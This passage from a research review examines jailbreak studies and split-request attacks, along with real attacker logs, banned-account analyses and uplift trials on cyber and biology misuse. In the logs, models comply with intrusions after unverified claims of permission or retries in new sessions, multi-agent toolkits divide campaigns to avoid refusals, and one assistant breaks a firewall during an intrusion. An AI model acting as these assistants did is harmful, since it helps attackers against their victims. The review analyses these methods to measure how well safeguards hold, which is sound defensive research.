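In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse questions with known answers, using 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions, 1,000 school maths problems and a set of competition maths problems graded by difficulty. They instructed Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters to refuse the topic, and also fine-tuned the two smaller ones to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to sound harmful, and the model refused 92.8% of them because of its existing safety training. They used a matching set about harmless oddities such as unicorns to check that strange wording alone had not made the problems harder.

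The team then tried eight jailbreaks and calculated what each one cost:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model answered, which separates the quality of the answers from the chance of getting one. If a model scores zero on direct requests, the recovered share is the share of questions it answers after the jailbreak multiplied by (1 − tax). A jailbreak that gets answers to half the questions at a tax of 20% therefore recovers 40% of the withheld ability. This method is less reliable when a jailbreak seldom works, because the few questions that the model answers may be easier or harder than the rest.

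The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The 70-billion-parameter model normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems, and the worst jailbreak cut that by 91%, to about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the tax reached 26%, even though two jailbreaks got answers to more than 99% of the questions. Jailbreaks that worked about equally often could have very different taxes.

The artificial refusals did not cause the loss. When the team reversed them directly, the models scored as well as before.

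Multiple-choice questions understate the tax because a model can get some of them right by guessing. The 70-billion-parameter model normally answered 79.2% of the biosecurity questions correctly, and blind guessing would get 25%. A jailbreak that left the model able only to guess would therefore show a tax of just 68%. Maths problems with open answers avoid this limit because guesses are rarely correct.

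Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as high on the largest model as on the smaller ones, and no higher on harder problems. The worst jailbreak removed more than 80% of the accuracy on the hardest competition problems and even more on school maths. They had expected that larger models might lose less accuracy and that accuracy might fall more on harder problems.

### Stronger models keep more of their ability

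*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about model strength. The four researchers, all at Anthropic, tested five of the company's models with 28 jailbreaks, most of which came from outside testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The tasks were five sets of harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly on biology. For every combination, the team tried ten ways of asking, both with and without the jailbreak, and kept the best score in each case, because a real attacker would also look for the wording that works best.

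The table shows accuracy averaged over the five sets. The last column is the average of the five relative losses, so it differs slightly from the relative loss calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Average accuracy after a jailbreak | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
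| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

After a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still beat Sonnet 4.5 working normally and came close to Opus 4.5, so an attacker would have lost roughly one generation of progress.

Even the 7.7% depends heavily on one set of questions, about cloning DNA in the laboratory. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort fell from 97.0% to 73.2% on that set, but lost an average of only 3.5% on the other four. The cloning scores are consistent with a test of 33 questions, so the normal score probably means 32 right out of 33, and choosing the best of ten ways of asking may have raised it.

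Averaging over 28 jailbreaks also treats the attacker as picking one at random. The jailbreak that best evaded Anthropic's filters reduced this configuration's ability by only 2%, and a well-informed attacker would choose it. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's ability when they argue that it is safe to release.

Jailbreaks seemed to reduce accuracy more on tasks that require more reasoning. To estimate how much reasoning each question set requires, the researchers compared each model's normal score when it answered immediately with its best score when it could reason first. Reasoning added about 1 point on the biology questions from WMDP and 25 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. Averaged over the models, jailbreaks removed 12.0% of the accuracy on WMDP and 21.8% on the graduate-level questions. Five sets are too few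 to establish the pattern, and the researchers call it suggestive.

### The agentic biology test

Zhu and colleagues also ran the cleanest design, giving a willing version of Claude Opus 4.6 an internal set of open-ended biology tasks. The model worked as an agent, using tools and delegating work to other agents. It attempted 30 tasks without a jailbreak and 30 with each of nine jailbreaks.

The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks reduced that score by 40.0% on average, to about 35%, and the reduction ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the jailbreak. On the multiple-choice sets, the same model had lost between 8% and 15%.

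Zhu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and a practised attacker might adapt them better and lose less of the model's ability. The agents also followed some jailbreaks for only part of each run, and following them throughout might have reduced performance more. With 30 tasks per condition, the ranking of individual jailbreaks is uncertain too. The size of the average loss still matters for cyber misuse, because a break-in is more like a long agent task than a set of single questions. If the result holds, scores on questions overstate how much of a strong model's ability a jailbreak preserves in practical work.

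### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that the loss in answer quality depends greatly on the jailbreak, and that some jailbreaks cause almost none. The headline figures make the studies seem to disagree more than they do, since Nikolić and colleagues' 92% is their worst result and Zhu and colleagues' 7.7% is an average. Scoring rules don't explain the rest of the gap. Nikolić and colleagues left out unanswered questions, while Zhu and colleagues divided by all questions, which should make Zhu and colleagues' losses look larger.

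Model strength probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. On WMDP's biology questions, a rough measure of capability, the strongest Llama model in the older study scored 82.8%, about the same as the weakest model in the newer study, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 82.2%. The jailbreak tax may stay high until a model is capable enough to handle the jailbreak and the question together, and then begin to fall.

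The choice of jailbreaks also matters. Some in the older study reworded the request, which can lose part of the question, and even a more capable model can't recover details missing from its prompt. The newer study's jailbreaks changed how the question was presented but kept its content. Nobody has run the same set of jailbreaks on both groups of models, so the effects of model ability and jailbreak choice have not been separated.

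The results on task type conflict less than they seem to. Nikolić and colleagues varied the difficulty of maths problems, all of which require reasoning, while Zhu and colleagues compared questions that need reasoning with questions that mostly need recall. Answers could degrade more on tasks with many steps, whether or not each step is hard.

### What splitting costs instead

These percentages don't apply to split requests, because a jailbreak adds extra material for the model to process while it works on the question, whereas each part of a split request is short and plainly worded. Splitting has its own drawbacks, which is why it lowered accuracy in Brown and colleagues' control even on questions that models answer freely.

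Splitting a request can make the answers worse because the model is missing context. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 harmless tasks, including writing code, querying databases and calling other software. The models received each task either whole or over several messages, starting with the general aim and adding one detail at a time. The average score was 39% lower when the task was split. On the coding tasks, it fell from 72% to 51%.

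The models kept 95.1% of their normal score when the same pieces arrived together in one message, so dividing the text did little harm. Scores fell because the details arrived late. Models guessed at missing details, proposed a solution too early and then stuck to it. Strong models lost about as much as weak ones. Repeating all the details in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it reached when given the whole task at the start.

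Most of the loss came from models becoming less reliable. A model's score in its better runs fell by 16% on average, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. An attacker who can test the results and try again would therefore lose less than the drop in average score.

Laban and colleagues tested requests that gave the details of a single task over several turns. With split requests, the model has no early guess that could skew its later answers, but it also isn't told what each part is for, and that information might have helped it choose between several reasonable answers. Answers to split requests could therefore be better or worse than those in the multi-turn tests.

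Newer models may also lose less over a conversation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that models without special training lost at least 31% of their score on maths problems when the problems were delivered over several turns, and that special training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, although the automated judge did not see the tool results from earlier requests, which may have distorted the comparison. However, *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that recent leading models still did worse when users clarified or revised their requests than in matched single-turn tests, and that the loss could grow in longer conversations.

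Errors also accumulate. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 542 programming tasks in which the user added requirements over eight turns. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the code lost some behaviour that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. A mistake in one part of a split request can spread in a similar way.

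Finally, someone has to assemble the parts. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents that each built one feature of a program succeeded less often than one agent building both. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These agents worked as equals, whereas an attacker's plan would normally come from one source, so the figures indicate only that combining separately written code is hard in itself. It is presumably harder for a weak model or an inexperienced person, who may not notice that two correct parts don't work together.

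### Measurements on security tasks

Splitting doesn't always make an agent worse at security work. Nordio and Lotto (2026), in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, tested two small open models on security puzzles that require finding a hidden piece of text. When an ordinary attempt failed, a planning agent assigned new attempts to a worker that started each one with an empty memory and reported back. The experiment did not involve refusals.

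With the planner, the larger model's success rate rose from 23% to 39%. But four ordinary attempts at each puzzle reached 38% and five reached 41%, so most of the gain could have come from extra tries. The planner did use about a fifth fewer tokens than four ordinary attempts. The smaller model reached 19% with the planner and 20% with just two ordinary attempts. Nordio and Lotto also noticed that the planner tended to overcomplicate easy puzzles. The worker started with an empty memory, so old failures didn't clutter its work, and the planner could still see every report, including those from failed attempts. A planner that must keep each request harmless-looking has less freedom, so this experiment doesn't show how much answer quality an attacker would lose by splitting refused work.

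By contrast, in a small test by Saebo and colleagues, an agent using GPT-5.6 Terra did somewhat better on risky phases when it kept its earlier context. Refusals affected the results, so the test doesn't measure answer quality alone.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) summarises an experiment in which jailbroken coding agents produced malicious code in roughly 75% of multi-file cases, but at most a third of the outputs ran without changes. Agents often write broken code for harmless requests too, so measuring how much of that gap the jailbreak caused would require a comparison with a model that does the same work without being jailbroken.

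No published experiment appears to give a willing model the same security tasks both whole and split. Such a test would need three conditions: the whole task, the parts with a strong model assembling them, and the parts with a weak model assembling them. The drop from the first condition to the second would measure how much quality is lost by dividing the work, and the drop from the second to the third would measure how much is lost through poor assembly. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues asked developers for the access this test would require, which is to let researchers use willing versions of their models on harmful tasks with checkable results. They gave cybersecurity as their example.

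## Evidence from real attackers' logs

In all the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks and how to divide them. Records of real attacks show what people ask for when they choose the tasks themselves. Some of these records are prompt logs that attackers left exposed, and others are a developer's files on users it has banned. Nobody collected either kind to measure the effect of refusals, so they provide only partial evidence about split requests.

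### The logs that Cisco Talos recovered

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini log the user's prompts on the machine where they run. On 4 August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published a study of logs from attackers' machines. Axios, which interviewed Nick Biasini, one of the group's technical leaders, reported in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the attackers had exposed the files online through their own security mistakes.

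Cisco Talos calls its collection significant but gives no total for people, sessions or prompts. It describes about ten cases and gives the number of sessions for three of them: 2, 5 and 64. Session counts are a poor guide to volume, since the assistant took more than 4,200 actions in the case with two sessions and ran just over 500 commands in the case with 64. The cases fall into three groups: writing malicious software, running criminal operations on a larger scale, and searching for vulnerabilities. People in the last group sometimes wanted bug bounties, which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

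The researchers found no sophisticated technique for getting past refusals. Most of the time the attacker claimed to have permission, which the model could not check, and the model complied. The researchers also found attackers dividing risky work across sessions and files, and judged this effective, but did not count how many did it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* made splitting the headline finding, although the study gives more weight to unverified claims of permission.

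The clearest case of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit that runs an intrusion without a human operator. Its makers divided each campaign among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, none of which was given the whole objective. Cisco Talos found evidence of successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that the models refused. It attributes the lack of refusals to the division of work. That explanation is plausible and agrees with the experiments on agents, but nobody gave the same models the same campaigns as direct requests, so we can't tell from this case how much help the splitting recovered.

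The study concludes that safeguards gave little protection, but the individual cases are more mixed. One assistant refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and declined to build a form for stealing passwords. The same operator got help with password attacks in other conversations after briefly claiming to own the target. In another case, a man with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test his own defences. The assistant objected increasingly strongly as the purpose became clear, but it had already supplied the basic tool. MOCHA counted conversations of this kind as good behaviour.

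Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a separate investigation by Gambit Security that also found a refusal that did not last. A suspected ransomware operator used Claude Sonnet 4.6 during intrusions into six organisations in June 2026. In one of them, the model stopped after identifying a live system that the operator had no confirmed right to enter. The operator claimed permission in a new session and got the help. He repeated the request without dividing it, so counting every change of session as splitting would misclassify this case.

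### Skill and unrestricted models

Cisco Talos concludes that how much an operator gains from AI depends largely on his existing skill. Novices produced tools that worked to some extent but could not improve them much, while experts built pipelines for finding zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about).

The relevant skill need not be programming. One man ran a bulk-mail operation with a database of tens of millions of records. The researchers rated him intermediate to advanced at handling mass email and at most intermediate as a developer. The assistant built nearly everything, and much of the five sessions was spent fixing faults it had introduced. Because he knew the trade, he kept catching implausible delivery figures that a novice might have accepted.

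This evidence is partly circular, because the researchers judged each operator's skill from the same files that showed what they had achieved. An operator who got a lot out of the model would therefore tend to look skilled. If the finding is right, though, no single uplift figure describes attackers in general.

The study also documents one refused attacker who turned to a model without restrictions. A Spanish-speaking operator wanted to find flaws in small applications that run inside Telegram, and spent a long time trying to get a guarded model to help. He then moved to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, his agent copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users.

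The refusals delayed this operator but did not prevent the attack. The freely available model was good enough for the job, so measured misuse uplift on the same task would probably have been near zero. One case is not enough to show how often this happens. Several other operators in the study were refused and stayed with the same model until it complied, which suggests that they found it more useful than the alternatives or did not know of any.

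### Counting banned accounts

AI developers can see what their own users ask for, including attackers who never expose their files. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because the records were detailed enough to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. They summarised each account's activity and extracted the techniques from the summary, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

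The figures count accounts and techniques, not attacks, victims or requests. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware and 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, getting from one machine to others inside a network. Most of the recorded help was therefore with preparation. Guru and colleagues give no refusal rate for these accounts and do not say how many split their work.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the possible harm. Accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score also does not predict whether an attack would succeed. They add the ratings instead of multiplying them so that an account with dangerous code and no known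 victim still scores well above zero. GTG-1002, the espionage campaign known mainly from Anthropic's own report, scored 100 with only 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many.

These results seem to contradict the Talos study's findings on skill. The correlation between an account holder's technical skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its later threat report, that AI has removed the advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals.

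However, Cisco Talos measured what people managed to build and run, while Anthropic's score measured how worrying a person's use of the model was. A novice who asks for help inside a compromised network can score highly and still fail. How Anthropic selected accounts may also weaken the correlation. Investigators are more likely to notice an account if its user looks skilled or its activity looks dangerous, so unskilled people who asked for nothing alarming are mostly missing.

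Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains case studies but no comparable count. The company said that the cases "aren't typical misuse", as CyberScoop notes, and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. Nearly all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The more capable Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one case, which concerned copying a model's abilities rather than attacking a network, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

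*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a May 2026 report from the research institute RAND, describes a randomised trial with 157 volunteers. Half of those given AI had at least one request refused. A similar rate can't be calculated from either set of attackers' records, because nobody knows how many attackers asked for help.

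### Who and what the records leave out

The Talos study includes only attackers careless enough to expose their files, and Anthropic's count includes only those who did enough to be caught and left enough detail to analyse. Careful attackers are therefore under-represented in both, and splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces is one way of being careful. An attacker who spread the pieces over several accounts would leave little evidence in any of them, so the records probably understate the most effective splitting.

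Axios reports that some attackers appeared to use compromised company accounts, so some of the activity on a banned account may have come from someone other than its owner.

Recovered logs also leave out most people who gave up after a refusal. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with an attack, 900 give up when it refuses, and 100 get the help by claiming permission. Researchers who search exposed servers for attack tools will find some of the 100 but almost none of the 900, who built nothing to expose. Nearly every recovered log would show a refusal that failed, even though refusals had stopped 90% of the people. The Talos finding that safeguards accomplished little is open to this objection.

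Some of the people in the logs may not be criminals. Cisco Talos says it is hard to tell whether someone is testing a system for a client or only claiming to. One Brazilian operator kept proper test records and had a report from a security company, but he also attacked servers he had acknowledged did not belong to his target. If he was a legitimate tester for part of the time, a safeguard should not have withheld some of the help he recovered.

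Logs also often fail to connect the model to a result. The table gives the evidence for six of the Talos cases.

| Case | Evidence of the model's part | Evidence of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk-mail operation | Five sessions | Platform ran with constant faults; unclear whether a planned later campaign went out |
| Theft of passwords and keys from web servers | Instruction files for the assistant, but no conversation | File names point to data from 54 targets |
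| Mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines | Conversations that do not mention the mining tools | Up to 582 machines connected, and payments received |
| Attacks on Telegram applications | Conversations and the agent's own reports | Database of more than 1,300 users copied |
| Brazilian security tester | 64 sessions | About 1.9 million passwords tried, with no successful login |
| Unauthorised access to video streams | Two sessions | Recordings reached; attempt to take over a server failed |

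The mining operation has the strongest proof of income but the weakest link to AI. In the password case, the operator started from published research and demonstration code for a known flaw, and nobody knows how far he would have got with those alone. Even a complete log doesn't show what an attacker would have achieved without AI, so nobody can calculate misuse uplift or attacker uplift from it.

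Official reports do not necessarily add independent evidence. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the US Congress's audit office, lists examples of AI-assisted attacks from industry reporting, so the examples have the same limits as the original accounts.

### The tasks and splits that people choose

Logs are still the only direct evidence of what attackers ask for. Many of the requests look like ordinary systems administration, such as repairing a login service, renewing a password token or finding out why a program crashes. The ransomware operator in the Gambit investigation asked which of a victim's databases mattered most, and Help Net Security reports that Claude ranked them and pointed to the live production database and the store of client documents. A test made up only of exploits and attack questions would miss this kind of help.

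The logs also show that unskilled attackers often don't divide their work. The bulk-mail operator typically stated the outcome he wanted and left the assistant to choose the steps. Dividing a task sensibly requires some understanding of it, which GPT-4o supplied in DecompBench. An experiment that gives every attacker a competent plan may therefore overstate how much splitting helps novices, although Li and colleagues' results suggest that novices could ask a freely available model to plan for them.

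People who spread out their work did not always plan how to divide it. The man with the flooding tool asked for one change after another as problems arose in a long conversation, so his case is a multi-turn request. Hephaestus is closer to the experiments because its software assigned the parts in advance. A benchmark built only on planned divisions represents cases like Hephaestus better than cases like the flooding tool.

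In the logs, real attackers also kept going after errors, repeatedly sending the assistant back to fix its own mistakes. A fixed test like DecompBench doesn't count that persistence. The assistant could also make things worse. In one of the Gambit intrusions, Claude changed a firewall's settings, and the firewall then became unreachable.

Researchers could build test tasks from these logs, using the parts the attackers chose. Running the tasks in a sealed test environment would supply the results missing from the logs. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers and threat researchers build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. Researchers could use it to match banned accounts to known break-ins, which would fill some of the gaps in the table above.

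## From task scores to attacker uplift

Suppose a study finds that split requests succeed on 50 of 100 refused tasks. To conclude that attackers can now achieve more, a reader has to make five further assumptions:

1. The tasks resemble the work that attackers need done.
2. No other tool open to the attacker would have done the job.
3. A person can divide the task and assemble the answers as well as the study's software did.
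4. The task was what held the attacker back.
5. Nobody stops the attacker on the way.

A task score can overstate attacker uplift. In an invented example, a guarded model completes 50 tasks when the requests are split. If a free model can do 35 of them, the guarded model adds only 15. If a novice can manage the splitting and assembly for 8 of those 15, and could have got round 4 of the 8 in some other way, the uplift is only 4 tasks. The score can also understate uplift, because a persistent, skilled person may succeed where a script with one attempt fails.

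### Whether the tasks resemble real attacks

DecompBench mostly has agents misuse services inside an organisation, but two-thirds of the accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed used Claude to develop malware. The benchmark's scores are therefore weak evidence about malware development, the most common kind of help in those records.

A model can also do well on separate tasks but struggle with a complete attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability with both narrow tasks and cyber ranges. Each narrow task tests one skill, such as exploiting a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. One range has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around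 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but fell behind it on the cyber range. There it matched Opus 4.6 for eleven steps, then stalled, getting only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI can't tell whether such stalls come from a lack of hacking skill or from difficulty in sustaining a long plan. A split request is a set of small tasks, so a model could score well on the parts and still stall on the full attack.

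### What free models can already do

The most obvious alternative to a guarded model is an open-weight one, because its user can remove the refusals. AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

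That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the 32-step cyber range, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models even at release. AISI gives its cyber range results less weight because it has fewer cyber ranges than narrow tasks.

If the estimate is right, misuse uplift doesn't last long. Help recovered from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 might have been very useful to an attacker. By June, the attacker could get similar results on narrow tasks from GLM-5.2 for less money, without splitting requests. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task at advertised prices and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The open models' safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests.

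The estimate leaves out the newest closed models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI has seen, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later test that supports this caution. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it beat GLM-5.2 but came far behind the leading American models. Splitting requests to the strongest closed models could therefore still give an attacker a large advantage on the hardest exploits, even if it gives almost none on routine work.

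Much of the published evidence on split requests uses a far weaker baseline than GLM-5.2. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, for their main experiment and repeated the biology test with larger open models. The table compares the three models that seldom refused, with gains in percentage points.

| Free model | Score alone | With GPT-5's answers | Gain | With Gemini 2.5's answers | Gain |
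|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 25% | 45% | about 20 | 79% | about 54 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 | 88% | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 | 85% | 12 |

The top row comes from the main experiment, which had a slightly different set-up. The small model's score without help is approximate because Brown and colleagues describe it only as close to guessing. Even so, replacing the smallest model with Qwen2.5-72B cut the uplift from GPT-5 by about half and the uplift from Gemini 2.5 by more than half. The table omits Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B because their own refusals make them poor baselines.

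Part of the drop comes from the difficulty filter, which lowers Qwen2.5-7B's baseline to the level of guessing. The agreement filter favours Qwen3 because it was one of the models that had to agree, so the true uplift over Qwen3-235B may be above zero. Qwen2.5-72B was not used in either filter, so its gains of 10 and 20 points are the most trustworthy in the table.

An attacker with a stronger free model still scores higher, but the guarded model accounts for less of the score. Qwen2.5-72B with GPT-5's help scored 78%, against 45% for the small model with the same help. On the cybersecurity questions, the uplift over Qwen2.5-7B was already modest, and it might be very small over a stronger free model.

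Brown and colleagues argue that a guarded model could help even an attacker whose open model is just as capable. The developer may connect the guarded model to tools or private data that the attacker lacks. The two models may also have different strengths, so an attacker could, for example, combine one model's broad knowledge with the other's steadier reasoning over a long job. A guarded model might make up for a weakness like GLM-5.2's stall on the range, but nobody has measured this.

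### Two trials with biology novices

The remaining assumptions concern people, and the standard way to test them is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model. This tends to balance skill and motivation between the groups, so a difference in results too large to be luck probably comes from the model. The control group keeps its internet access because an attacker would have that anyway. In biology, two recent studies of novices produced results that look contradictory.

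Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 people with little laboratory experience through eight weeks of practical work. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed a sequence of three laboratory tasks. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%).

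The trial had too few successes to rule out a moderate effect. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Even if models had truly doubled the control group's success rate, a trial of this size would probably have missed it. When the researchers later pooled all five tasks in the study, they estimated that models raised success about 1.4 times, with an interval that still included no effect. Participants with models did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but their lead had mostly disappeared by the end.

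*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without models on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

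This study was smaller, with 57 people, and only partly randomised. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models, and the other 47 each worked in only one condition. A ratio also leaves out the starting point, since a fourfold increase could be from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 80%.

Both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, so the tasks can explain much more of the difference than the strength of the models can. In the computer study, a model could produce the answer and the participant only had to recognise it and pass it on, but in the laboratory the participant had to turn advice into physical work and complete every task in the sequence. The chat records also show that participants got usable instructions for one of the laboratory tasks, but on another the models often gave wrong details that novices couldn't spot.

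Benchmark scores therefore overstated what novices could do in both settings, though by different amounts. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using the same models. Hong and colleagues found that models with strong scores on biology tests did little to increase the number of people who finished the work. Hacking resembles the first setting because it happens on a computer, so a model running as an agent can do much of it directly, but it also resembles the second because a break-in needs a long series of steps to succeed.

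Neither study measured how much refused help people could recover. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, which is close to unrestricted access, although the models may still have been trained to refuse some requests. In the computer study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. They may have worked around refusals or met very few. The study had no comparison group using models that would not refuse, so it can't show how much help the safeguards blocked.

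### Studies of people on hacking tasks

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early human study of offensive work. In it, 62 Meta employees, half of them offensive security experts, spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a model and then an hour on a different one with Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts completed 6% fewer. Neither change was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge. Because everyone worked without the model first, practice could explain any improvement. Llama 3 405B is also far behind current models.

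The AISI-commissioned trial by Aguirre and colleagues at RAND fits the question much better. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 lower-skilled participants, half of them with AI tools, attempted challenges in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. The follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reports that the trial's uplift was not statistically significant and that participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI.

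That follow-up concludes that agents available by April 2026 put offensive capabilities within reach of many more people, including those without special expertise. It compares agents with humans and does not repeat the trial, so it doesn't show how much better a person does with an agent than without one. But if agents can do most of the work of an attack, a study of people typing questions into a chatbot no longer describes the threat well.

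A study of a university competition supports the same conclusion. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 participants in a 24-hour event with 17 new security puzzles. All of them had access to an AI assistant, so there was no control group. Vague prompts and missing context limited the teams more than the model's reasoning did. The researchers also ran autonomous agents, the best of which scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost about $96 to run.

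Participants in that competition also complained about refusals, and several called them the most frustrating part of using AI. The autonomous agents did not have this problem. Tang and colleagues suggest that some participants misunderstood the errors they saw. Another possibility is that agents break a challenge into small steps, which can unintentionally reduce refusals. The humans and the agents also used different sets of models, so the study can't separate these explanations.

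Other comparisons are even weaker. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), one of the researchers, a systems engineer with no hacking experience, solved four of five competition challenges using an AI hacking framework. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a larger contest in which about 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. Teams chose which side to enter, so the groups may already have differed in skill.

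No published study of offensive cyber work appears to have compared people whose requests a model refuses, people who split those requests, and people with an unrestricted version of the same model. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and the result combines the effects of refusals, workarounds and the participants' own limits.

### A weak model in place of a person

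Trials are slow and expensive; the RAND trial took about five months. Brown and colleagues' idea of using a weak model in place of a non-expert offers a shortcut. In a cyber test, the weak model might simulate someone with beginner to intermediate programming skill who handles each stage of an attack and passes the difficult parts to the guarded model. Researchers could rerun such a test soon after every model release and use the same substitute in every condition.

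However, the substitute uses the wrong baseline. Brown and colleagues' weak model answers from memory, whereas the control group in a human trial can search the internet. Measured uplift over the weak model therefore includes help that a person could have found with a search engine.

The substitute is probably also better than a novice at getting help. It divides a task whenever its instructions say to, reads every reply in full and never gives up. Zhang and colleagues' novices got less out of the models than the models could achieve alone, and less skilled players in the competition tended to repeat the same request, hoping for a better answer.

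People are often poor at judging AI replies, too. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 non-specialists use an AI assistant to spot phishing emails and network intrusions. Participants were more likely to accept confident suggestions, whether or not these were right. The tasks were defensive, but someone assembling the parts of an attack faces the same problem.

The comparison may reverse over a longer period. Tang and colleagues saw some participants with little or no background use the assistant to learn concepts, then solve challenges they couldn't solve before. A weak model that starts each task afresh can't learn this way. It also can't represent practised attackers. In Cisco Talos's account of recovered logs, attackers' skill largely determined how much they gained. So while the shortcut may overstate what a beginner achieves in an afternoon, it may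 understate what a determined person achieves in a month.

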